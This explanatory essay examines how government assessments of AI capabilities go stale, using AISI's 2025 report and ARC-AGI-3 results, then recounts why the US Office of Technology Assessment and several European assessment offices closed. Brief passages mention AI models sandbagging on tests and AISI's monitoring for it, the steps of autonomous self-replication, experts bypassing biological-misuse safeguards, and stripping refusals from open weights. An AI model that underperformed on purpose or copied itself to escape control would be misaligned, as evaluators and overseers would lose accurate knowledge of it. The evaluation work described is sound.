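# Keeping government assessments of AI capabilities current

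## What is a government capability assessment, and why does it go out of date?

A government capability assessment is a government's stated judgement of what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, based on tests and other evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since November 2023, published one, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Such assessments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when another developer releases a better one.

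An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, run on a particular model. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. It includes deciding how to word the prompts, which tools to let the model use, how much computing to pay for, and how many attempts to allow. Two competent teams can run the same evaluation on the same model and get quite different scores because one worked harder at elicitation.

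Technology assessment, an older and broader activity, is the publicly funded study of a technology's abilities and effects for legislators or ministers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this for the US Congress until 1995.

Hacking shows how an evaluation, a capability assessment and a technology assessment differ. An evaluation produces a number, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that one model completed on one occasion. A capability assessment draws a conclusion from many such numbers. AISI, for example, concluded that the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks, the work of someone early in a security career, half the time on average. A technology assessment would also have to cover who would use that ability, against which hospitals or banks, whether defenders would gain as much as attackers, and what a legislature could do about it. AISI did not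 go nearly that far. It told readers not to treat its report as a forecast, and warned that success in controlled tests may not carry over to real conditions, where delays, costs and awkward integration get in the way.

### From the test to the official's desk

AISI needed access to companies' models before it could reach its finding about apprentice-level hacking. Companies let AISI use their models through a programming interface, sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Testing cannot start until a company agrees, and the model AISI tests may differ slightly from the one customers later get.

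Testers then have to write the tests. For hacking, AISI sorted tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need, from a technically minded novice to someone with ten years in the field. Biology tests take longer to set up. AISI had people with doctorates answer the same questions as the models to establish a baseline, and checked in a laboratory that some of the procedures the models wrote would work. Testers can do much of this before a new model arrives, unless the model can do something that no existing task covers.

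Each model usually attempts each task ten times. If it succeeds three times, it scores 0.3 on that task, and AISI averages these scores across all the tasks. The margin of error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks. More attempts at the same tasks therefore do little to narrow the margin once the score for each task is steady. Adding tasks would narrow it, but people have to write them. Elicitation also takes time. AISI once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model.

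AISI then analyses the results and clears them for publication. It uses other AI models to grade open-ended answers, and its staff have to check those graders. It withholds the details of high-risk tasks to avoid helping anyone misuse them, and it names no model or company in its charts, so someone presumably checks every figure against those rules. The finished report covered models released up to October 2025 and came out on 18 December, so even the newest had been available for nearly seven weeks. Some results were older, such as the trend in the length of hacking tasks, which stopped in the middle of the year.

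For most readers, the longer delay came before any of this. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI explained that for two years it had mainly shared results inside government and with AI companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds national security partners and foreign counterparts to the list of recipients. An official who received the results could have known in 2024 what a member of parliament learned at the end of 2025. A finding also keeps ageing after publication, while officials draft guidance, argue over a budget or wait for a bill. The time spent running the tests is probably a small part of the total delay.

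### How fast the subject moves

AISI's headline figure was that performance in some areas was doubling about every eight months. The figure comes from hacking tasks and measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not the share it gets right. Experts first estimated how long each task would take a skilled human. AISI then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a method it took from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Doubling every eight months multiplies it by about 2.8 each year. AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace may have been faster. It expected similar but not identical rates in other fields.

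Results on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-3 changed much faster than that. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test as a set of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few possible actions and isn't told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so trying every option earns little. Human testers could solve all the games, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

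By July, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for one new model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for the model's November successor.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
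|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | 0.5% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. Even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% when ARC Prize varied how much reasoning it could do. Oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

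OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gave the 62.7% alongside it. Both numbers are correct. The lower, standard figure is fairer for comparing companies. ARC Prize defended standard figures on those grounds when OpenAI published higher scores of its own in July, The Decoder reported. A government that wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model needs the higher figure. An assessor who publishes a single number should at least state which setup produced it.

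### Four ways a finding goes stale

The obvious cause is the arrival of a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was correct for that model in July and remained correct in September. But by September it was false to say that frontier models in general could barely play these games, because GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard setup. Readers can more easily check whether a result is still current if it comes with a model name and a date. AISI gave dates but not names, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the top-scoring model in one of its charts has since been surpassed.

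Sometimes a finding needs correcting even though there is no new model, because it was too low from the start. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's staff investigated their model's puzzlingly low score and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues then raised it to 95.35% with software that has the model write out each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan inside it. Neither gain involved retraining the model. Part of the second gain comes from the tools, as ARC Prize pointed out about a similar arrangement, because its human testers could not run code.

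AISI had the same problem. Two weeks of extra work on one model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, and the better setup needed only about 13% as much computing to reach a 25% success rate. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them and does not give them as much computing as it could. This kind of staleness is harder for a government to deal with, because watching for new releases will not catch it and it casts doubt on the results for every older model tested with the same setup. A model that underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would produce the same error. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs of such reasoning and found none, though it acknowledged that its monitoring could have missed some.

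Saturation is a fault in the test that arises when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which doesn't show how much the model had improved. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models under the standard setup, where Faisal gives scores of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. But *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the researcher Samuel Albanie as writing "Arc-agi-3 is dead".

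The useful life of these tests has shortened with each version. The first, from 2019, remained useful for about five years. The second came out in March 2025, and the winning score in its competition rose from 24% that year to 91% in 2026. The third lasted about six months before a model reached 99.9% in any official setup, and ARC Prize plans a fourth for early 2027. A test can also become less useful in a less visible way, when developers train on large numbers of similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed Google's Gemini 3 using the correct code numbers for the colours in an earlier version of the puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of such material in training. Scores on such a test keep rising, but it becomes harder to tell how much the models' abilities have improved.

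Finally, an assessment can go out of date because the world changes, even if the model, the setup and the test stay the same. Suppose an assessor finds that a dangerous skill exists only in models that companies run on their own computers, behind their own safeguards. That conclusion becomes false once an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, acquires the skill. Using other organisations' data, AISI put the lag between the best proprietary models and the best open ones at four to eight months. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a recent example, a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and compressed enough to run on one graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The questions and the setup differ from those in the official tests, so this score does not put the open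 model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But it is far higher than the official scores in March, when no frontier model reached 1%. An assessor who repeated every old evaluation on the old models would get the same scores as before and miss this change.

### What ages slowly

Some findings in an assessment stay current longer than others. One of AISI's more durable findings is that more capable models are not reliably harder to misuse. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of scientific knowledge, with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into defence. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past another's, though the two were released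 only six months apart. Neither time is much of a guide to the next model, but the explanation for the difference will probably hold for several generations of models: developers had added monitoring, trained models to refuse more reliably and fixed known vulnerabilities quickly.

Accounts of how a risk arises stay current for a similar reason. To spread across the internet unaided, a model would have to obtain computing power, copy itself there and keep its access. AISI tests simplified versions of these steps, and the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but the steps stayed the same. The difficulty of protecting open-weight models changes even less, because it follows from publishing the weights. Anyone who has the file can train away the refusals and switch off any monitor, and the developer can no longer fix that copy. Even so, AISI mentioned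 early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data may help, so findings of this kind are still worth rechecking occasionally.

Claims about what AI cannot do deserve much less trust, including those that sound theoretical. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines to master an unfamiliar game, even once machines could finish one. GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. AISI's report contains more modest claims of this kind, such as that models in 2025 still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Each such claim needs a date and someone assigned to retest it.

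## Why did the US Congress close its Office of Technology Assessment?

OTA opened in 1974 and published about 750 documents, from book-length assessments to short memoranda, before it closed on 29 September 1995. Critics often complained that its reports arrived too late to be useful, which makes OTA an obvious precedent for a body whose subject changes every few months. They also accused it of bias and of repeating other agencies' work, and it closed in a year when a new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending. Working faster should make an AI assessment body safer from closure if OTA closed because it was slow, but would not protect it much if the cause was political.

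### Advice the president did not control

In the early 1960s Congress was voting more and more money for research, but it depended on the executive branch for most of its technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) concluded that Congress created OTA mainly because it wanted independent advice. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who introduced the bill to create OTA in 1970, also wanted early warning of technology's harmful side effects, especially on the environment. Opponents called that idea "technology arrestment" and suspected it was a covert way to regulate, so Daddario and his allies increasingly stressed independent advice.

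When the House debated the OTA bill in 1972, H.R. Gross, an Iowa Republican, asked why the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could not hire the few extra people needed. The charge of duplication therefore predates OTA. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to the president appointing four members of OTA's governing board. The House agreed, filled the board with members of Congress, and passed the bill 256 to 118. The final law gave the board six senators and six representatives as voting members, with equal numbers from each party.

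### How OTA produced a report

Only a committee chair, OTA's board, or its director in consultation with the board could start a study, so an ordinary member of Congress could not order one. OTA also required the committee's senior minority member to agree to a chair's request, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2005), and the board had to approve each request.

A small team, usually two to six people, then recruited an advisory panel of people with conflicting views. For a 1993 study of the drug industry's costs and profits, the panel included economists, activists and company officials. The team read the existing research, held workshops, commissioned papers and sent its drafts through several rounds of outside review. Perhaps 2,000 outside experts helped OTA in a typical year.

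OTA did no testing of its own because the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. When a committee asked about polygraphs in 1983, OTA's staff reviewed other people's experiments. They concluded that polygraphs detected deception in criminal investigations better than chance, though with considerable error, and that they had no scientific validity for screening staff. Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs in 1988.

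OTA normally set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that OTA was not allowed to recommend a single policy, but OTA staff had looked for such a rule and found none. Five of them examined 18 reports and interviewed congressional users for an internal review, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), and judged that seven of the reports contained stated or implied recommendations.

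On average, those 18 reports were 254 pages long and took 26 months. The quickest took about six months and the slowest more than 36, and most cost between $300,000 and $600,000. The averages are rough because managers had picked the reports as examples of good analysis and OTA kept poor records of when studies began. Still, the 26-month average is close to the 18 to 24 months that Leary and The New Atlantis give for a typical study.

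OTA had a small budget. It received $21.3 million for 1995, after Congress took back $0.7 million during the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress also capped its permanent staff at 143. Some counts of its staff are closer to 200, probably because they include contractors.

### Reports that missed the vote

Robert Walker, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, complained that OTA took so long to finish its big studies that Congress had already written the legislation they might have influenced. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation. But he said that OTA's researchers, when asked, issued shorter interim reports or testified at hearings about results from unfinished studies.

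The record partly supports both men. The average study in the 1993 sample took longer than the two years a Congress lasts. Congressional staff told OTA's reviewers that reports were often not ready when committees met to amend bills. Some committees were at fault because they asked too late for a full study to help them. In other cases, OTA agreed to a schedule without having the staff free, or underestimated the work.

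OTA did provide Herdman's interim help, but *Policy Analysis at OTA* warned that interim products fitted badly with advisory panels and outside review, and inevitably delayed the final report. One team spent as much time analysing bills as on its full assessment. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, described the benefit to Congress in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. In the late 1980s, after OTA had published an assessment bearing on the Clean Air Act, both sides of the committees asked its staff to model whether particular provisions would affect a given state. At that stage the analysts were probably more useful than their report, because they could answer questions about a bill that was still changing.

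OTA could also finish a whole study quickly. *Exploring the Moon and Mars* took about six months. *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took 15 months with only one person working on it, who thought a colleague's help would have brought it under a year. Congressional staff considered both reports useful. Each study's director had already run several OTA studies and knew something about the subject, which suggests that a good part of the usual two years went to learning. The reviewers recommended more experiments with short assessments, but warned that OTA might need smaller panels and might have to pay its outside reviewers to work faster.

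A late report could still be useful if its subject changed slowly. The reviewers knew of several cases in which Congress drew heavily on an OTA report for a law passed about five years later. Julie Gorte, a former OTA staff member, told The New Atlantis that the office mostly dealt with slowly developing problems rather than immediate threats. Yet critics in the 1970s, including the advisory council's outgoing chair in 1975, complained that OTA paid too much attention to immediate problems and neglected long-term effects.

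### Computer security, 1993 to 1995

Computer networks were a much more immediate concern. On 27 May 1993 Senator William Roth asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the security and privacy of networked information, in a letter reprinted in OTA's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*. He wanted the report by spring 1994 and asked OTA to build on its last report about computer security, from 1987. Senator John Glenn and Representative Edward Markey joined the request that summer. Roth announced the finished report in the Senate on 22 September 1994, nearly 16 months after his letter. This was fast for OTA, but at least three months later than he had asked.

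Government policy changed while OTA was working on its report. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a form of encryption for which the government would hold spare keys, so that investigators with legal authority could read intercepted messages. The proposal was so controversial that OTA shifted the report's focus towards how government regulates encryption. After the report had gone to press, the State Department announced that American manufacturers could export some encryption products to customers in approved countries without a separate licence for each customer. The report was therefore out of date on this point before it was published.

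Walker's charge only partly fits this case. The report came out late in a Congress whose House committees had already fought over encryption exports. But that Congress did not pass the export bill, so the question was still open when the next Congress met in 1995.

The Senate committee then asked OTA for more help preparing hearings and legislation. In December 1994, OTA held a workshop with 20 people, about half of whom had contributed to the report or reviewed it, and asked them what Congress should do next. The result was OTA's *Issue Update on Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1995), which is dated June 1995 in its recommended citation and September on its cover.

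OTA's staff summarised the 1994 findings, updated the background material where they could, described the new export rule and added a chapter on recent developments. They told readers to use the *Issue Update* together with the original report. The update's opening chapter cites a newspaper story from 11 April 1995, so some of its evidence was only about two months old in June. The time between editions of the assessment had dropped from about seven years to nine months.

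This update comes close to what a government assessing AI would need. OTA kept the findings that still held, such as that an organisation's top managers must set a security policy before technical safeguards can do much good, and concentrated on what had changed. But the update depended on a committee's request, and nothing obliged OTA to return to the subject. Another edition would have been natural in 1996, when the National Research Council was due to finish a study of encryption policy, but OTA had closed by then.

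### Whether other agencies did the same work

Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, told the House in 1995 that he had found "serious duplication". He said GAO and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research questions, could do the same work. He also praised OTA's professionals and called its service invaluable.

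OTA's work overlapped somewhat with GAO's, but in one case the second opinion was well worth paying for. In 1994 both agencies examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. GAO had pointed out several problems. OTA judged the upgrade sound but warned that planners had not thought enough about how staff would use the machines. The New Atlantis reports that Congress then used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars, many times OTA's annual budget.

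Congress's handling of a 1995 compromise is better evidence of how seriously it took the problem of duplication. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who would have chaired OTA's board, proposed moving most of its analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service. His plan would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million, which would have met most of any objection to the cost of keeping two offices. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed a merger, arguing that the two agencies worked so differently that combining them would harm the Congressional Research Service. The transfer never became law. GAO had no equivalent programme running either, since it began technology assessments only seven years after OTA closed, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*.

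Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, similarly objected that members could get advice directly from scientists and did not need staff in between. Members could call any scientist, but they would still have to decide which one to believe. Blair answered that Congress needed an independent person to check the quality of everyone else's information, something like a house inspector.

### The charge of bias

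Suspicion of OTA's politics began with Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat and the first chair of its board. At first, board members could place their own aides on OTA's staff. When Daddario resigned as director in 1977, newspapers reported that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for an aide. Both men denied it. A Republican quit the board and called it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, stopped board members from placing their aides, but the suspicion lasted. Donald Lambro, a Washington journalist, wrote in *Fat City* (1980) that OTA's studies concentrated on Kennedy's favourite issues and always matched his views.

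The most bitter dispute was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a paper on lasers and similar weapons in space. Ashton Carter, a physicist who wrote it under contract and later became secretary of defence, concluded that the chance of a working shield was too remote to be a basis for national policy. OTA had produced the paper without its usual advisory panel. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the president's programme. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper and they commended it, but Heritage complained that they were also unsympathetic to missile defence. OTA published a fuller and more balanced report in 1985 and another in 1988. Both were still pessimistic, and Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious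 and distorted".

OTA's own reviewers found lapses in objectivity, mostly minor, in at least a third of the 18 reports they reviewed, and thought one could be accused of outright advocacy. They heard no complaint that OTA consistently favoured either party. But one outside expert said that it tended to offer options involving more federal action, and the reviewers confirmed that few reports included options for less. The reviewers and a group of former congressional staff also disagreed about which reports had lapses. Both groups read ten of the same reports and each found lapses in five, but they gave the same verdict on only four of the ten, slightly worse than chance would produce.

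Bias is a weak explanation for when OTA closed. Its last report on missile defence came out seven years before the closure, and its budget kept growing afterwards, peaking in real terms in 1992. Blair, who was at OTA during the dispute, doubts that it was the most significant cause, but he is hardly neutral. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans privately thought OTA too liberal to keep paying for but rarely said so in public. Such opinions leave little trace in the record, but they probably made OTA an easier choice once Republicans were looking for something to cut. Yet Houghton, OTA's chief defender in 1995, was a Republican, and so was Henry Hyde, who spoke for Houghton's compromise.

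### Few users and an easy target

A handful of conservative members tried to end OTA's funding in 1993 and failed. Republicans then won control of both chambers in November 1994, for the first time in four decades, on a platform that included cuts to Congress's own spending. According to Coates in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, their leaders wanted to show that they were serious by starting with Congress itself. OTA accounted for roughly 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little money, but it allowed the new majority to say that it had abolished an entire agency.

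The election also removed many of the people who knew what OTA did. Blair told Statecraft that about a third of the members were new. Most of them had never used OTA, because it had served committee leaders. Members who had sat in the minority had seldom ordered a study. John Gibbons, who had directed OTA for 14 years, explained its weakness to Leary: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." In 1995 the House did not appoint its members to OTA's board, which left only the senators on it.

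Other agencies had similar faults and survived. Blair, who later worked at the National Academies for 20 years, said the Academies struggled with lateness perhaps more than OTA had. People sometimes complained that even the Congressional Research Service was slow. But that service answered questions from any member, so every office had some reason to keep it, and the Congressional Budget Office supplied figures that Congress needed for its budget decisions. GAO's headcount fell by 39% between 1992 and 1998, a loss far larger than OTA's entire staff, but GAO was big enough to survive the cut.

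Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* compares OTA with these three agencies and links experts' strategies to the structure of their institutions. OTA answered to an evenly divided board, which gave it good reason to be cautious and balanced, and it earned respect that way. But this arrangement also kept it out of contact with most of the people who would vote on its budget. Blair recalled that OTA's staff had less job security than the other agencies' staff because they worked on terms much like those of congressional aides. Those terms let OTA change its expertise as subjects changed, which is useful for assessing fast-moving technology, but they presumably also made OTA easier to close.

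### How much slowness mattered

OTA survived an attempt to close it in 1993 but not in 1995, after the majority in Congress had changed. Slowness alone cannot explain the difference, because OTA's reports had been taking about two years for a long time and Herdman was already trying to shorten them. Board members had warned him before his appointment that OTA would have to be more efficient and timely, and he had reorganised its programmes and cut the number of managers.

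OTA's opponents also recommended a slower replacement. Packard and Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the campaign against OTA, both suggested that the National Academies could do some of its work. According to The New Atlantis, the Academies regularly took longer than OTA and sometimes took two years to properly begin a study. This suggests that getting answers before a vote was not the opponents' main concern.

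Slowness hurt OTA, but it was probably a secondary cause of the closure. Each report that missed a vote left a committee with less reason to defend OTA later. Slowness also gave critics an argument they could use without mentioning Kennedy or missile defence, and OTA's director had to concede that it was partly true. Blair lists timeliness as a real cause of the closure, after the lack of support among ordinary members and the appeal of abolishing a whole agency. A quicker OTA would have had a better answer to Walker and perhaps a few more supporters on the committees, but it would probably still have closed in 1995 unless it had also won over members outside that small circle.

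## Why did other technology assessment bodies close, shrink or survive?

Denmark and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, closed their technology assessment offices in 2012. Nearly every party in both places agreed to the closure, whereas OTA had closed after control of Congress changed. Slow reports were not the stated reason for either closure. Other offices have lasted for decades, including Germany's, which has never been especially quick.

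### Closed by agreement

The Danish Board of Technology began in 1986 as a temporary body, and a 1995 law made it permanent. The research minister chose four of its eleven governors, while unions, employers, local authorities and research councils nominated the others. Members of parliament could not be governors. The Board's state grant for 2011 was 10.5 million kroner, or about €1.4 million, according to the bill that abolished it, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). The Board earned about the same amount from outside projects, according to *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), a comparison of parliamentary offices.

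The Board was best known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and then writes its own conclusions. Its longer projects included one on Denmark's future energy supply, which ran from 2004 to 2007 and involved building a new computer model of the energy system. All the parties in parliament supported the resulting scenarios, which were used in negotiations on an energy strategy in 2007. When members of parliament needed help sooner, the Board answered their questions, arranged hearings and wrote briefing notes.

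On 15 November 2011 every party in the Danish parliament, the Folketing, agreed to add 300 million kroner to a reserve for research. They paid for this partly by ending the Danish Board of Technology's grant, which was equal to 3.5% of the increase. The bill contains no complaint of lateness, bias or poor work by the Board. The final law, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), is dated 18 June 2012 and took effect two days later. The Board's staff and projects then moved to a private foundation. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, had already ruled out a regular grant for the foundation. In *Svar på L 79* (2012), he told a parliamentary committee that such a grant would defeat the purpose of the closure, but that parliament could buy the foundation's services like any other customer.

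Nobody in parliament held out for the Board. The Danish entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, published by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, attributes this to "block politics". According to the entry, left and right had stopped looking for common ground and so had less use for neutral advice, and requests for parliamentary hearings had dropped sharply in five years. This is more or less the Board's own account, and it faults the politicians. But the Board had also chosen to serve a wider public. Its director, Lars Klüver, told Ganzevles and van Est that he did not always see parliament as the most important actor and did not want to be judged on whether every project was relevant to it. That view of technology assessment is reasonable, but it is risky for an office that depends on parliament for half its income.

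Three days after the deal, the heads of the Board's sister offices abroad protested in an open letter, EPTA (2011), that Denmark had a leading role in their field, but they had no say in the Danish budget. The foundation received about €1 million to cover the change and expected a yearly turnover of €1.2 million to €1.4 million, roughly half what the Board had before. But it gained some security, because politicians cannot abolish a private foundation.

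The Flemish institute was much closer to its parliament, which voted unanimously to create it in 2000 and housed it in the parliament building. Half of its 16 board members were politicians, from every party, and the other half were outside experts. It had a staff of about eight and received about €1.5 million a year from parliament, later €1.3 million. The institute contracted out most of its research and hired science writers to turn the results into dossiers of 35 to 65 pages.

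Three academics evaluated the institute after its first five years and were broadly positive. At their suggestion, parliament gave committees a simpler way to request short answers, such as those the institute produced on cyberbullying and road pricing. Demand for these answers grew, but producing them took time away from longer studies, and the institute still sometimes struggled to contribute to current debates.

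In November 2010 the Flemish parliament's governing bureau set up a working group to review three of the parliament's four attached bodies. The Green representative walked out the following May, complaining that the group was moving too quickly towards closure. On 24 October 2011 the bureau decided that the institute would close by the end of 2012. According to EPTA's entry on Flanders, the bureau's reason was that a parliament should not finance research that others could do better. The Flemish government moved the research, with a good part of the money, to a technology institute called VITO. Parliament had planned to get advice from a committee of members and scientists instead, but soon dropped the idea.

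Party politics probably mattered too. Social democrats and greens had campaigned for the institute, some politicians still regarded it as theirs, and the 2009 election had moved Flanders to the right. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues argue in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies* that technology assessment in Belgium was tied to particular parties despite its claim to be neutral. Yet Van Oudheusden (2013) found in *The Politics of Independence and Neutrality* that the institute repeatedly declined to take positions in order to protect its reputation for independence. This caution does not seem to have won it many defenders. The press paid more attention to the other bodies under review, and the institute was the only one parliament abolished.

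In French-speaking Wallonia, an advisory council took on technology assessment in 1994 and gave it up in 2002 after four studies. Delvenne and colleagues report that neither the parliament nor the government had ever formally asked it for a study.

### A guideline that angered surgeons

The US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) had the opposite problem, because its advice was definite enough to cost people money. Congress created it in 1989 within the federal health department. Its expert panels reviewed medical evidence and wrote guidelines for doctors on treating common conditions. In December 1994 it published a guideline on acute low back pain, which stated that most patients would recover without surgery.

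Spine surgeons responded with a campaign against the agency in Congress, just as the new Republican majority was looking for programmes to cut. Some Republicans also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health reform. The House tried to end its funding in 1995, but the agency survived with a budget cut of about a fifth. In 1996 it stopped writing guidelines but kept reviewing evidence, leaving medical societies and others to turn the reviews into advice. Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 1999, dropping "policy" from its name.

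The guideline's effect is hard to separate from the politics of that year, since OTA closed in the same round of cuts although it had issued no guidance to surgeons. Even so, the agency responded by giving up the work that had provoked organised opposition and keeping the work that others could use as they chose. A government AI tester could face similar opposition if one of its findings delayed a company's product.

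### Germany, Britain and the Netherlands

Germany's office, known as TAB, began as a compromise. In the late 1980s the Greens wanted an academy for public debate and the Social Democrats wanted a parliamentary commission, each with 40 to 50 researchers. Employers feared a bureaucracy that would hold back industry. The Christian Democrats proposed a small unit run by an outside research institute, and the other parties accepted it as the minimum they could all agree on. A research centre in Karlsruhe won the contract in August 1990 for a three-year trial. Parliament made the office permanent in 1993. It has renewed the contract or put it out to tender about every five years since then, and the Karlsruhe centre has kept it throughout.

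When Ganzevles and van Est studied TAB, it had eight researchers in Berlin and cost parliament €2.045 million a year, including €613,000 for outside expertise. A parliamentary committee decides what it studies, guided by a small group with one member from each party. This group works by consensus, which prevents a majority from using TAB against the opposition but may also keep the most contentious topics from being chosen. TAB's reports usually contain no recommendations. They become official parliamentary papers, so the relevant committees have to put them on their agendas, even if some only note that they have received them.

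TAB is slow. It took three or four months just to choose its topics from one batch of requests. It has a separate type of study, the innovation report, for fast-developing subjects with little evidence, and it does narrower monitoring studies alongside its full assessments. A slow report can still stay relevant for years. In a debate four years after TAB's 2003 study of nanotechnology, members of parliament credited the study with influencing research programmes.

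Demand for TAB's work was high. Committees and party groups sent it 67 requests in the first quarter of 2010, and it could not cover about half the questions even after merging many of them. TAB had also survived a change of majority, which OTA did not. When Social Democrats and Greens won a majority in 1998, they could have reopened the argument about which model was best, but they left TAB alone, apparently because it worked well enough for every party and they did not want to lose that agreement.

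Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 on donations, because Parliament would not at first pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and later made the office permanent. A board of members from both Houses and outside experts oversees it. It mostly produces briefings of about four pages that summarise the evidence without making recommendations. Doctoral students write many of these during three-month placements. Any member can use a POST briefing, whereas only a few committee leaders could order an OTA study.

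The Dutch Rathenau Institute also dates from the 1980s but is much less cautious. The education and science ministry funds it, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences is its administrative host. It often makes recommendations, and it tries to start public debates as well as inform parliament. Its study of the global trade in human tissue and other biological material, for instance, produced a book and a television documentary. The institute has changed its methods several times. In 2004 it added a department that studies the Dutch research system, which gave people outside parliament another reason to want the institute.

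Ganzevles and van Est group technology assessment offices by who helps run them. They place POST and TAB with OTA, in the group run by parliament and scientists. POST and TAB survived, so this arrangement alone cannot explain why OTA closed. The Rathenau Institute, GAO's office, and offices in Norway and Switzerland belong to a group in which government and the wider public also take part. Every office in that group survived. Having several sponsors may well be safer than having one, but a body that already has broad support would also find it easier to attract several.

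### GAO's slow start

In 2002 Congress asked GAO, its auditor, to try technology assessment. The first report, on using biometrics such as fingerprints at the border, came out that November. GAO did little of this work for years afterwards. The Congressional Research Service lists 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, with none between April 2005 and July 2010 or between September 2011 and July 2015. (Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) counts 18.) In 2004 senators wanted GAO to take on only studies that the leaders of both chambers supported, and money was short. An office with its own budget might not have lasted through a five-year gap, but GAO had plenty of other work.

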